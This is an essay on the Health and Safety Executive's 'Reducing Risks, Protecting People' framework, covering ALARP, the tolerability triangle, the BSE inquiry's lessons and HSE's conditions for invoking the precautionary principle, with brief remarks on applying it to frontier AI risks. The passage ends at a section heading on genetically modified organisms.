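# Scientific uncertainty and precaution in HSE's Reducing Risks, Protecting People, and their use for AI risks

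## What Reducing Risks, Protecting People is and how it decides

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), or R2P2, explains how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) decides which risks to regulate and how strictly. HSE enforces the law on work-related risks to workers and the public in Great Britain. A discussion draft published in May 1999 drew more than 150 responses. The final version came out after BSE ("mad cow disease"), rail accidents and food scares had increased public demand for such explanations.

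Much of R2P2 concerns familiar dangers such as unguarded machinery. It also covers hazards such as genetically modified organisms and suspected carcinogens, where the science is too unsettled for anyone to estimate the chance of harm reliably. This part of the procedure makes R2P2 worth considering for frontier AI models (general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability of their time), because the chance that one will cause serious harm is also very hard to estimate.

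### The 1974 Act and the two sides of the law

HSE's powers come from the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974. The Act grew out of a review in the early 1970s by a committee under Lord Robens. The committee concluded that ever more rules and inspectors could not make work safe, and that primary responsibility should lie with the people who create risks and those who work with them. The Act therefore places broad duties on employers, the self-employed, manufacturers, suppliers and others, whom R2P2 calls duty holders. They must protect their workers and any members of the public their activities may affect, but they have considerable freedom in how they do it.

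More specific regulations sit beneath these general duties, and Approved Codes of Practice sit beneath the regulations. A court can find an employer at fault for departing from a Code unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in some other way. Guidance, the lowest level, is advice and not law. In 2001 a separate Health and Safety Commission proposed new regulations to ministers, while HSE advised the Commission and enforced the law.

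R2P2 describes the regulator's side of this arrangement. HSE stressed in the preface and paragraph 2 that the aim was to open its own decisions to scrutiny, not to tell duty holders what to do. A duty holder's risk assessment is normally limited to its own undertaking. The firm considers who might come to harm, then uses existing good practice to identify what it must do to comply. HSE assesses risks much earlier and more broadly. It often has to create the good practice that firms will later follow, and it can consider effects on society well beyond any one firm. Its assessments cover public concern about a hazard as well as the danger to each person.

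Many firms told HSE during the consultation that they would like to copy its approach. HSE welcomed this, provided they allowed for the different context in which a regulator works. An AI developer that used the procedure to govern its own models would be in the same position as these firms, because it would be applying a method designed for a regulator to risks it creates itself.

### Hazard, risk and "reasonably practicable"

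R2P2 distinguishes between hazard and risk, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A hazard is the potential of something to cause harm, arising from its intrinsic properties. A risk is the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something of value in a stated way. A flammable liquid is hazardous wherever it is, but the risk depends on how much a firm stores, in what tanks, and who works nearby.

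In a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal gave "risk" a broader meaning. It held that the word in section 3 of the 1974 Act means "the possibility of danger", so a prosecutor need not prove actual danger. HSE took this to mean that a firm must properly address anything on its premises that presents such a possibility. It limited this duty to what is reasonably foreseeable, because examining every conceivable hazard would burden firms with useless work. HSE relaxes this limit when the consequences could be grave enough. A severe earthquake is too unlikely for most British employers to plan for, but HSE considers it proper to plan for one at a major hazard site, where it could set off a greater catastrophe.

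Nobody can guarantee absolute safety, so the general duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable", which limits how much a firm must spend on safety. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a taskforce's report on British nuclear regulation, explains that regulators and firms often call this requirement the ALARP principle, under which firms must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable".

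The test behind the phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). It compares the quantity of risk with the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, that the measures to avert it would require. A duty holder may decline a measure only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, with the risk insignificant by comparison. Unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the test is weighted towards safety from the start and places the burden of proof on the party that wants to do less.

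Suppose that a safety system costs £120,000 and that the harm it would prevent has a value of £100,000. A plain comparison of costs and benefits rejects the system. Under *Edwards* the firm would probably have to install it, because a cost one-fifth above the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. (Where the benefit is a lower risk of death, HSE uses a standard sum, the value of preventing a fatality, which stood at about £1 million in 2001.)

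Most firms never need to do this arithmetic. HSE starts by expecting controls to at least match relevant good practice, whatever the estimated risk in the particular case, and it finds that good practice is usually enough. It looks for good practice first in legislation, approved codes and government guidance, and then in standards produced by bodies such as the British Standards Institution and by trade and professional associations. New or little-studied hazards have no settled good practice, so HSE must go back through its whole procedure to work out what controls would be adequate.

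### The tolerability triangle

ALARP governs how far a firm must reduce a risk. To decide whether society should accept the risk at all, R2P2 relies on a framework that HSE first developed for nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on what levels of risk from nuclear power stations were tolerable for workers and the public. HSE responded in February 1988 with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, which it revised in 1992 after public comment and an inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point.

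Under the 1992 text, a regulator can reach one of three findings about an industrial risk. The risk may be so great, or its outcome so unacceptable, that society must refuse it. It may be so small that no further precaution is necessary. If it falls between these extremes, whoever creates it must reduce it to the lowest practicable level, taking into account the benefits of the activity and the cost of further reduction. HSE also distinguished there between accepting a risk and tolerating it, and R2P2 keeps this distinction. Accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it stands, while tolerating it means living with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and continuing to reduce it where possible.

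In R2P2, HSE extended this scheme from nuclear power to every hazard within its remit and drew it as a triangle. Height represents the level of risk, which here combines the danger to individuals with society's concern about the hazard. The top band is the unacceptable region, where HSE would rule out an activity whatever its benefits, unless its operators can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. The bottom band is the broadly acceptable region, which contains risks that people treat as trivial in daily life. The tolerable region lies between them and is where ALARP mainly applies.

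The design is a compromise between three simpler rules, none of which HSE considered suitable for every risk. A rule that gives everyone an equal right to protection sets an upper limit on risk, but it can lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases. A rule that balances costs against benefits sets no such limit. A rule that demands the best available technology ignores cost, and would require furniture workshops to install the clean-room equipment used in medicine factories. The equal-protection rule dominates at the top of the triangle and the balancing rule lower down, with technological standards supplementing both throughout.

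For risks of death, HSE attached figures to the boundaries:

| Boundary | Risk of death to an individual, per year |
|---|---|
| Limit of the tolerable, for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Limit of the tolerable, for members of the public on whom others impose the risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| Upper edge of the broadly acceptable, for both groups | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE describes these limits as guidelines for use with common sense, and says the upper limits "rarely bite". One reason is that actual death rates are far below them. In 1999/2000 the rate in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) was 1 in 12,984, about one-thirteenth of the limit for workers. In construction it was 1 in 21,438, and in services 1 in 388,565. HSE gives two further reasons. The limits come from the activities that are hardest to control, and hazards dangerous enough to approach them usually provoke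 a public reaction that decides whether the risk is acceptable before the limits are applied.

Public concern can also lead HSE to act on a very low risk. The yearly risk of death from gas in the home averaged 1 in 1,510,000 across the population in the late 1990s, which is in the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some of the deaths occurred where landlords had skipped simple safety checks and put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. A separate criterion applies to single industrial accidents that could kill 50 or more people.

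All these numbers are usable only if someone can estimate a yearly probability of death. Where nobody can, the three regions still exist, but HSE has to judge which one a hazard belongs in. Paragraph 141 makes the degree of precaution part of that judgement.

### Six stages, and where uncertainty enters

Paragraph 58 of R2P2 divides the work of reaching a decision into six stages.

1. HSE decides whether the issue is primarily one for the health and safety authorities or belongs elsewhere, for instance with Parliament.
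2. It defines and characterises the issue, which usually means identifying the hazards and assessing how likely they are to cause harm, to whom and how severely.
3. It examines the available options, from doing nothing to an outright ban, and their merits.
4. It adopts a course of action, as far as possible one that the interested parties will support.
5. It implements the decision through new law, codes, guidance or enforcement.
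6. It evaluates the results and revises the decision if necessary.

HSE first deals with uncertainty when it characterises the issue. R2P2 uses "uncertainty" for cases where the regulator knows which factors matter but cannot precisely describe the likelihood of harm or its effects, and "ignorance" for cases where it is unaware of some of the factors, such as a hazard that nobody has identified. HSE addresses ignorance by involving many disciplines and showing outsiders its thinking early.

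The remedies for uncertainty depend on its source. When data are sparse, statisticians can state confidence limits and test how much each doubtful input affects the result. When the model itself is in doubt, such as a model of how a crack grows in a pressure vessel wall, HSE relies on peer review and rival hypotheses. If no one can test these hypotheses, HSE uses expert judgement, and confidence then depends on how it chose the experts and managed their biases. Some systems are so sensitive to their starting conditions that no one can predict them. At this stage HSE also decides whether to invoke the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying preventive action against serious harm.

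When HSE considers the options, the less it knows, the more it leans towards strict measures, particularly if the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. It also has to stop gathering information at some point, because a regulator can use the need for another study as an excuse not to decide, which R2P2 calls "paralysis by analysis".

When it adopts a decision, HSE has to satisfy interested parties about how it handled the uncertainty and whether its assumptions were plausible, so it undertakes to be open about both. At this stage it may give more weight to how bad the harm would be than to how likely it is. In the final evaluation, HSE asks whether better data would have produced a better decision and whether new knowledge has made the earlier good practice obsolete.

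In practice, HSE often returns to an earlier stage when it learns something new, and it may skip stages when it has to act fast. HSE also warned in 2001 that some of its past decisions did not fit the scheme, and that European directives, the source of most new safety law at the time, could require it to adopt measures it would not otherwise have chosen. R2P2 is therefore good evidence of the procedure HSE meant to follow, but weaker evidence of what it did in any particular case.

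### Its readers and its present standing

In October 2004, HSE published *Evaluation of Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (Rick, 2004), a study of R2P2's readers. It found that the document met its objectives for most readers but served some groups better than others. It recommended presenting the content in several forms for different needs and promoting it more widely. According to HSE's summary, the researchers used a telephone survey to establish how far R2P2 had reached, then held interviews and focus groups. The findings concern reach and transparency, and the study did not set out to test whether the decisions themselves were sound.

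HSE still uses the document. HSE's web page *Reducing risks, protecting people*, updated on 31 July 2024, describes it as the approach HSE inspectors use to evaluate risks and says HSE would not expect the average duty holder to look at it. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* lists it with the ALARP guidance and notes that a detailed index has been added to the electronic version.

Some of R2P2's institutional detail is out of date. It describes HSE as the licensing authority for nuclear power stations, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) formally separated from HSE in 2014 (*Office for Nuclear Regulation post implementation review 2022*, 2022). ONR kept R2P2's framework and states that its own guide to risk-informed decisions does not replace or contradict R2P2.

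The framework has recently been challenged in nuclear regulation, the field where it began. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* blamed an overly conservative, process-driven culture for disproportionate decisions, and argued that the government, not individual regulators, should define the national standard for tolerable risk. The UK government responded on 13 March 2026 with *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), and ministers told Parliament that an independent expert panel would review how regulators and industry interpret the tolerability framework in nuclear work. The law firm Reed Smith, in *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, gives June 2026 as the panel's deadline and reports that the government also plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. These reforms concern nuclear sites, but the *Edwards* test also applies in every other industry,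 so a statutory definition written for nuclear sites might be hard to confine to them.

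## The BSE crisis and the pressure to explain risk decisions

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, appeared in Britain in the mid-1980s. For about ten years, ministers had to decide how to protect people who ate beef without knowing whether eating it was dangerous. The government took some substantial precautions while repeatedly telling the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 it announced that BSE had probably spread to humans. Public trust in official statements about risk suffered badly, and HSE, though not a food regulator, came under the same pressure as other public bodies to show how it reached its decisions.

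The fullest account of what went wrong comes from a public inquiry led by Lord Phillips of Worth Matravers, a senior judge. It began work in January 1998 and published its report on 26 October 2000. Its terms of reference covered the official response up to 20 March 1996 and required the inquiry to take into account "the state of knowledge at the time" (BSE Inquiry, 2000). Phillips and his two colleagues therefore had to judge officials by what they could have known when they acted.

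### A new disease and a provisional opinion

Government vets identified BSE as a new disease in November 1986. They traced its spread to meat and bone meal, a protein supplement made from the remains of animals, including cattle. In July 1988 the government banned feeding this protein to cattle and sheep.

That measure addressed the danger to cattle, but the danger to people was much harder to assess. Sheep had suffered from a similar disease, scrapie, for more than two centuries, and nobody had found any sign that it harmed people who ate their meat. If BSE was scrapie in cattle, beef was probably safe too, but no one had tested this analogy. Diseases of this type can also take many years to produce symptoms, so the absence of human cases in 1988 was very weak evidence of safety.

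In the spring of 1988 the government asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to chair a small working party on BSE. Farmers could still legally send visibly sick cattle to slaughter for food. The working party advised in June that these animals should be destroyed, and compulsory slaughter began in August. According to The Telegraph, Phillips concluded that officials at the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food could have decided this without a committee, using the information they already had.

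Cost may have affected the working party's advice from the start. Southwood told the inquiry in March 1998 that Sir Derek Andrews, the ministry's most senior official, had hoped the group's recommendations "would not lead to any increase in public expenditure". Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998) also reported that Andrews disputed this in a letter, saying no record supported it. Southwood's recollection of a conversation ten years earlier cannot alone establish that money influenced the advice. But it illustrates the risk that advisers will allow for the budget without saying so, leaving ministers unable to see how much safety they are giving up.

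The working party reported in February 1989. It thought that cattle would probably be a dead end for the infection and that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health, but it added that the implications would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. It suggested that manufacturers of baby food should avoid certain kinds of offal but recommended no equivalent protection for older children and adults.

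Under the ALARP test, the working party could not have relied on the low likelihood of harm alone. It would have had to compare the whole risk, a small chance of an extremely serious outcome, with the cost of each precaution. Brain and spinal cord have little commercial value, so discarding them would have cost little. The argument for keeping offal out of baby food also seems to apply to food for adults, who could eat the same tissue in pies and sausages. On this reasoning, there was already a good case in February 1989 for removing the most suspect tissues from all human food, even if the working party was right that harm was unlikely.

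The Health Foundation summarises one of Phillips's recommendations as a call for reasonable precautions even where a risk to humans appears unlikely. This resembles ALARP in that even a low-probability risk may call for precautions, and their cost still counts. It is looser than the legal test, however, because "reasonable" does not by itself require anyone to prove that a rejected measure would have been grossly disproportionate.

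### The offal ban and the campaign of reassurance

Ministers soon went further than their advisers. In June 1989 they announced that they would ban from human food the cattle offal most likely to carry the infection, including brain, spinal cord and spleen. The ban took effect in England and Wales that November. It mattered mainly because it covered apparently healthy animals as well as sick ones. Cattle usually incubate BSE for several years, so removing only the visibly sick would have left many infected animals in the food supply.

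The government introduced the ban before the science was settled, when there was no evidence that BSE had harmed anyone. But it played down the ban's importance as a public health measure because it did not want to suggest that beef had been dangerous.

This reassurance became harder to sustain in May 1990, when vets found a similar brain disease in a domestic cat. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so the case weakened the analogy with scrapie on which the reassurance was based. John Gummer, the agriculture minister, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

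Phillips found that the government sincerely believed the risk to humans was remote and was preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, according to the summary in Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament. He did not find that ministers had lied, but his inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. *Whitehall condemned over BSE* (Brown and Jones, 2000) quotes the inquiry's finding that officials and ministers followed an approach "whose object was sedation".

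According to The Independent's *Public misled over BSE*, the inquiry also found that scientific advisory committees had repeatedly softened their assessments of the risk to avoid worrying the public. This is a more serious fault than careless publicity, because a minister given a candid assessment can still choose strong precautions while speaking calmly in public, but one given a softened assessment may choose weaker precautions without realising that anything is missing. The inquiry set out the general rule that "Uncertainty can justify action" for new diseases that might affect people, and recommended that committees should not dilute their assessments to avoid public alarm.

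On 20 March 1996 Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, told the House of Commons about ten people with a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal human brain disease. The government's scientific advisers thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban. In response, the government kept older cattle out of the food supply, a control it later lifted, and the European Union banned exports of British beef.

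BSE killed, or led to the destruction of, more than 180,000 British cattle, and farmers lost millions more to precautionary slaughter. The official UK count of deaths from vCJD is 178, the most recent in 2016, and many of the victims were young. This toll is far below some projections that scientists published in the late 1990s, when nobody knew how many people were incubating the disease. It does not justify the earlier reassurance, because in 1989 and 1990 no one had evidence that could have ruled out a much larger epidemic.

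### How the opinion came to be treated as settled

The working party had given a provisional opinion based on very little evidence. Phillips found that officials and ministers later cited it as if it had shown scientifically that the risk to humans was remote. They repeated the reassuring conclusion for years and seldom mentioned the caveat.

One cause was the way government used expert committees. The Telegraph reported that Phillips thought Whitehall was too ready to set one up whenever a problem arose, and should do so only where it needed outside expertise. He also objected to treating scientific advice as if it decided policy, which was the job of ministers. Southwood and his colleagues could estimate how likely BSE was to infect people, but deciding whether that likelihood was low enough to leave suspect tissue in food also depended on how bad the harm might be, what a ban would cost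 and how much risk the public would tolerate. Once ministers treated the scientific estimate as if it settled that decision too, nobody had to defend the decision openly.

Another cause was that researchers were slow to look for evidence that might have overturned the opinion. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which draws on case studies of delayed responses to hazards, gives several examples. The agriculture ministry's early position relied partly on the belief that cows did not pass BSE to their calves. Research to check this did not begin until 1989, three years after vets had identified the disease, and it eventually showed that cows did pass it on. Scrapie from sheep was the favoured explanation for the origin of BSE, but experiments on whether it could infect cattle did not begin until 1996. Nobody had ever surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking cattle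 were entering the food chain.

Throughout this time the government pointed to the lack of evidence that beef was dangerous. The European Environment Agency called this a classic case of mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm". The criticism is strong because a lack of evidence is reassuring only if someone has searched in a way that would probably have found the harm. In 1990 an honest summary would have been that scientists had not yet done much of the relevant work.

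More research does not always help, though, and some of the delay came from too much care. Phillips found that one piece of advice came late because of the wish to perfect the document, and remarked that "the best became the enemy of the good" (quoted in The Telegraph). In R2P2, HSE warns about the same failing, which it calls "paralysis by analysis". The practical difficulty is to take a precaution early while continuing to investigate whether it is adequate. With BSE, the government often took early precautions but did too little to check that they were adequate.

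### Precautions on paper and in practice

Much of what went wrong happened after ministers had made a defensible decision. When the government banned the suspect protein from cattle feed in 1988, it gave the trade about five weeks to clear existing stocks. Some feed companies and farmers kept using them after the ban began, and thousands more cattle became infected.

Another technical weakness of the ban was that feed mills could still use meat and bone meal for pigs and poultry, often on the same equipment that made cattle feed. Officials assumed that a cow would have to eat a large amount of infected material to catch BSE, so they did not worry much about traces left in the machinery. Experiments later showed that a piece of infected tissue the size of a peppercorn could be enough. More than 40,000 cattle born after the ban developed the disease.

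R2P2's terms help to separate two kinds of gap in what officials knew. The risk that BSE could infect people was a matter of uncertainty, because Southwood had identified it but its likelihood was unclear. The danger from tiny traces in feed was closer to ignorance, because the people who designed the ban had not seen it as a significant route of infection. Early monitoring of cattle born after the ban could have helped with that ignorance by showing that infection was still getting through, whereas better estimates of a known risk would not have.

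The offal ban had similar problems. Slaughterhouse workers had to remove the whole spinal cord from each carcass, but in 1995 government inspectors found pieces still attached to carcasses already passed as fit for food. Some factories also used machines to strip the last scraps of meat from cattle backbones, and this could carry fragments of cord into cheap meat products. The government did not ban this use of the backbone until December 1995, six years after the offal ban came into force.

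These failures support the view that, over BSE, the government failed more in carrying out precautions than in adopting them. Phillips came close to this view. He regarded the government's main measures as sensible, but found that it had not always introduced them in time or enforced them adequately. If this view is right, clearer instructions, proper inspection and realistic tests of whether the bans were working would have changed more than a stricter rule about when to take precautions.

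The view is persuasive for the spread of BSE among cattle, where a ban existed but banned material still got through. It is less convincing for the human deaths. If the advisers were right in March 1996, the first ten people with vCJD were infected before the offal ban existed, so better enforcement could not have saved them, though an earlier ban might have. The long delay in removing visibly sick cattle from food and the decision to leave cattle backbones in use were also failures to adopt precautions.

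Poor enforcement also shared some causes with the reassurance. Hansard records the inquiry's finding that the government failed to communicate the possible human risk to the public or to the people who had to implement and enforce the precautions. A slaughterhouse worker who had heard for years that beef was perfectly safe had little reason to treat a missed strip of spinal cord as a threat to life. The same influence affected senior officials. The Independent quoted the inquiry's finding that, although they could see objectively that the risk was there, "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen".

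### Reform in government, and BSE's influence on R2P2

Just Food, a trade news service, counted 167 recommendations in the Phillips report. The government published an interim response in February 2001 and a full one that September. Phillips discussed his conclusions in April 2001 at a meeting with the government's chief medical officer and chief scientific adviser. The lessons he stressed included better surveillance of animal diseases, care in the use of expert committees, coordinated research and open communication with the public (Foundation for Science and Technology, 2001). Participants welcomed the government's new formal guidelines and codes of practice for advisory committees as an outcome of the BSE experience.

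BSE influenced these reforms over several years, and some came before the inquiry finished. The government issued its first general guidelines on scientific advice in policy making in March 1997 and revised them in July 2000, three months before Phillips reported. The Food Standards Agency, which took over food safety from the agriculture ministry, opened in April 2000. The 2001 response and the code of practice for scientific advisory committees, issued in December 2001, are easier to connect with the inquiry's criticisms. Shared guidance for government departments on the precautionary principle came in 2002.

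The May 1999 draft of R2P2 came out more than a year before the Phillips report, and the tolerability framework is older than even the Southwood report, so neither can be a response to the inquiry. In the preface to the final version, HSE cited BSE only as one of several public concerns that had "intensified the call for openness" and did not mention Phillips.

The revisions that HSE listed in the preface, such as a greater emphasis on risk assessment, came from the consultation, and HSE did not attribute any of them to BSE. The evidence suggests that the crisis made it more urgent for HSE to explain its decisions in public, but nothing in the preface indicates that the crisis changed how HSE made them.

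Like the officials whom Phillips criticised, HSE still wanted to "help reassure the public". R2P2 proposed to do this by explaining HSE's decisions, including how it handled gaps in scientific knowledge. HSE also wanted to understand better what concerned society, whereas the officials handling BSE had mostly seen public concern as something to prevent. Explaining the reasoning and doubts behind a precaution allows readers to challenge it. It also helps inspectors and workers see why the precaution matters, which the government had failed to explain to the people enforcing the offal ban.

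## Deciding whether the precautionary principle applies

HSE invokes the precautionary principle only under two conditions, not whenever the science is incomplete. Paragraphs 86 to 92 of R2P2 set out these conditions and explain how HSE identifies gaps in the science and responds to each kind. The paragraphs fill barely two pages and leave some terms undefined. The Interdepartmental Liaison Group on Risk Assessment (ILGRA), which promoted consistent methods across British government departments, later adopted almost the same conditions. ILGRA's *The Precautionary Principle: Policy and Application* (2002) explains them more fully.

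### Ignorance and uncertainty

Uncertainty in R2P2 concerns factors that the regulator has identified, whereas an ignorant regulator has missed a factor, usually without knowing it. Andy Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, gives the example of halogenated hydrocarbons, chemicals that seemed inert and harmless until scientists realised they were damaging the ozone layer. More precise tests of their toxicity to people would not have revealed this damage, because it was happening in the upper atmosphere.

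The remedy for ignorance is therefore to search more widely for hazards, so HSE consults many disciplines and shows outsiders its thinking early. In 2001 it spent about a quarter of its resources on gathering information about risk, not counting what inspectors learned on their visits. But no regulator can tell when it has found every hazard, so a list that looks complete is only weak evidence that nothing is missing.

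HSE needs a reason to expect harm before it invokes the precautionary principle, so it cannot apply the principle to harms that nobody has thought of.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Knowledge uncertainty, in HSE's terms, comes from sparse statistics or random errors in experiments. Suppose 2 of 400 workers who use a new solvent develop a liver disorder. The observed rate is 0.5%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence limits run from about 0.06% to 1.8%, a thirtyfold range. HSE would then use sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the assessment with different values to see whether the result changes. If the same controls are appropriate at both ends of the range, the uncertainty does not affect the decision. Otherwise, a larger study of the solvent becomes a priority, although HSE accepts that further research is sometimes impossible or too expensive.

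Better information does not in itself make anyone safer. HSE gives the example of engineers who often inspect a critical component. They learn more about when it will fail, but the chance of failure stays the same until somebody repairs it.

Modelling uncertainty concerns whether the regulator has correctly represented the process that causes harm. In HSE's example of the cracked pressure vessel, engineers use the properties of the metal and the stresses it has undergone to predict when and how the vessel will fail. They use these predictions to decide what metal to specify and how closely to monitor the vessel in service, but other engineers could reasonably model each factor differently. HSE relies on peer review and rival hypotheses to address this uncertainty. Where no one can test the rival hypotheses, it relies on experts, whom it must choose in a way that avoids even the appearance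 of bias.

The last kind of uncertainty is limited predictability, where tiny differences in starting conditions lead to very different results. HSE describes this problem but offers no remedy. More accurate measurement may extend a forecast a little. Beyond that, a regulator would have to choose controls that work reasonably well whichever outcome occurs.

None of these kinds of uncertainty automatically triggers the precautionary principle. Knowledge uncertainty is the least likely to trigger it, because statisticians can often quantify it.

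### The two conditions

Paragraph 91 contains the test itself. HSE invokes the principle where both of these conditions hold:

- **Good reason.** Empirical evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis gives good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote.
- **Uncertainty.** The available science on likelihood and consequences is so uncertain that HSE cannot evaluate the possible outcomes confidently enough to continue with the assessment.

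The good-reason condition depends on how well the claim that harm could happen is supported, and does not require a high probability of harm. HSE accepts two ways of meeting it. The first is to show that the activity, product or situation resembles others that already carry a substantial risk. A new industrial fibre might qualify if it were as thin and durable as asbestos and lodged in the lungs in the same way. The second is to give a sound theoretical explanation of how the harm would come about, with peer review where necessary. ILGRA lists direct empirical evidence as a third way. R2P2 mentions such evidence in paragraph 91 but does not develop the point.

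HSE's two methods, analogy and peer-reviewed theory, both have weaknesses. The conclusion drawn from an analogy depends on the comparison chosen, and some comparisons make a hazard look safe, as the one with scrapie did for BSE. Peer reviewers can check that each step of a theory is coherent and fits what scientists already know, but they cannot establish that the steps will occur.

R2P2 does not define "serious" harm. ILGRA refers more loosely to "harmful effects", and suggests judging them by their severity, whether they are irreversible, how many people they affect, how far they spread and what further effects they set off. ILGRA also bases the uncertainty condition on the best scientific advice available in the time allowed for the decision, so research that will settle the matter in ten years does not prevent a regulator from invoking the principle now.

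A hazard can be extremely dangerous without meeting the uncertainty condition. ILGRA's example is a large chemical plant that handles products well known to be flammable or toxic. Regulators are strict with such plants because an accident could be severe and harm people living nearby, and because the public dreads such accidents. This strictness does not come from the precautionary principle, since scientists understand the hazard well enough to assess it conventionally. ILGRA contrasts this with BSE and genetic modification, where scientists could not determine the risk definitively even with the best science of the time.

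The lack of a numerical estimate is not enough to meet the uncertainty condition either. In 1993 HSE studied crowd safety at Pinner Fair, which brought about 50,000 people a year into the narrow streets of a London suburb. Its staff watched the fair being set up, run and dismantled, compared it with codes of practice and similar events, and ranked the risks on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high", without calculating a probability of death. This was enough to justify changes to the layout and organisation, and a follow-up in 1994 found significant improvements. HSE did not need the precautionary principle because it could evaluate the outcomes confidently without numbers.

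Conversely, precise numbers can hide uncertainty that would meet the condition. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, yet the results of equally authoritative studies differed by many orders of magnitude, and together they could support almost any ranking. A regulator that read only one of them would conclude that ordinary assessment had worked. Stirling also warns in *Uncertainty* that political pressure to justify decisions encourages officials to treat every environmental problem as open to precise probabilistic analysis. When judging whether the uncertainty condition is met, it is therefore sensible to check whether independent studies agree, as well as how much uncertainty each one reports.

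### HSE's diagram and Stirling's matrix

In Appendix 1 of R2P2, HSE uses a diagram to show how its assumptions change with uncertainty. Uncertainty about likelihood increases down the vertical axis, and uncertainty about consequences increases from left to right. In the upper left corner, where both are small, HSE carries out a conventional risk assessment and can test its assumptions. As either uncertainty increases, HSE has to make more precautionary assumptions that nobody can test.

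At the bottom of the vertical axis, HSE has little idea how likely the event is, so it assumes the event will happen and concentrates on the consequences. At the far right, it does not know what the consequences would be, so it assigns some to the hazard. How severe these should be is a separate decision. Both uncertainties are greatest at the lower right, in the direction labelled "towards ignorance". There, HSE relies on past experience of the generic hazard, meaning the wider family of hazards to which the new one belongs. HSE does not explain this approach in the text, but elsewhere it compares novel hazards with similar existing ones and requires stringent controls.

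Stirling classifies incomplete knowledge along the same two dimensions. As *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* explains, he distinguishes four conditions by how much people know about the possible outcomes and how much they know about the likelihood of each. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows:

| Knowledge of likelihood | Knowledge of consequences | HSE's approach | Stirling's term |
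|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Conventional risk assessment | Risk |
| Poor | Good | Assume the event happens | Uncertainty |
| Good | Poor | Assign supposed consequences | Ambiguity |
| Poor | Poor | Rely on experience of similar hazards | Ignorance |

HSE uses "uncertainty" more broadly than Stirling, who follows the economist Frank Knight. In 1921 Knight reserved the word for what cannot be measured. The liver disorder in the solvent example is therefore a matter of uncertainty for HSE, but Stirling would count it as risk if the statistics were reliable.

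The largest difference is over ambiguity, which for Stirling arises when experts disagree about how to frame the options or what counts as a harm or a benefit. Suppose a new crop lets farmers clear weeds more thoroughly, leaving fewer seeds for birds. Ecologists might predict this accurately while people still disagree about whether it is a harm of the crop or an ordinary result of efficient farming. If HSE simply assigned a consequence, as its diagram suggests, it would decide that dispute without examining it.

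HSE does recognise the problem under another name. When it defines an issue, it considers how different framings would affect the answer, such as whether replacing old railway carriages is a question of transport policy or of public safety. But it does this before it assesses uncertainty, and the two conditions in paragraph 91 include no check for disagreements that persist. Stirling would have advisers report these disagreements by setting out each reasonable interpretation and the assumptions behind it. This makes the politics of a decision easier to see, though somebody still has to choose between the interpretations.

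Stirling's treatment of ignorance also goes further than HSE's. He asks whether people could reverse the effects of a technology if it turned out badly, whether institutions could change direction, and whether it would be safer to pursue several alternatives at once. These questions are useful even when nobody can name a specific harm. By HSE's own definition, a regulator can be confident about every factor on its list and still be ignorant of one it has left off. HSE's diagram obscures this by making ignorance look like the far end of a scale of uncertainty.

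### The Science Museum case and acting on consequences alone

HSE acknowledged that some people had challenged the practice of assuming that an event will happen, whatever its probability. It suggested that they may have done so because the 1974 Act refers to "risks" and never to "hazards". HSE's answer relies on the Science Museum case, in which the Court of Appeal read "risk" as the possibility of danger.

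Inspectors had found the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease in two cooling towers on one of the museum's buildings, but nobody had fallen ill. The museum's trustees argued that the prosecution had not established any actual risk to the public, but the court upheld their conviction on 9 March 1993. XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger* reports that the court held that requiring actual danger would result in "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act. The judges emphasised that the purpose of the relevant sections was preventive.

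HSE concluded that it could give likelihood and consequences different weights. It may consider the consequences alone where they are particularly serious or the likelihood is very uncertain. The law requires only a possibility of danger, so a regulator can legally act without knowing the probability of harm. If the law required proof of actual danger, a regulator could not control a hazard until it knew that harm was likely.

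The ruling supports a narrower conclusion than HSE drew from it. It concerned section 3 of the Act, and HSE extended the interpretation to the other sections. The bacterium was already well known to cause the disease, so the court did not have to decide how speculative a danger section 3 could cover. The duty in section 3 also applies only so far as is reasonably practicable, so showing that a danger is possible does not determine how much a firm must spend on controlling it.

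In a later case, *Regina v Porter* (2008), the Court of Appeal set a lower limit by holding that a risk must be real and not merely hypothetical or fanciful. A three-year-old boy had jumped from some steps in a school playground, injured his head and later died. The playground had many other steps and walls from which a child could jump, and none had caused any problem. The court overturned the headmaster's conviction. It was dealing with an everyday danger and did not mention scientific uncertainty, but its limit resembles the good-reason condition because both require more than being able to imagine an accident.

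### Releasing a genetically modified organism

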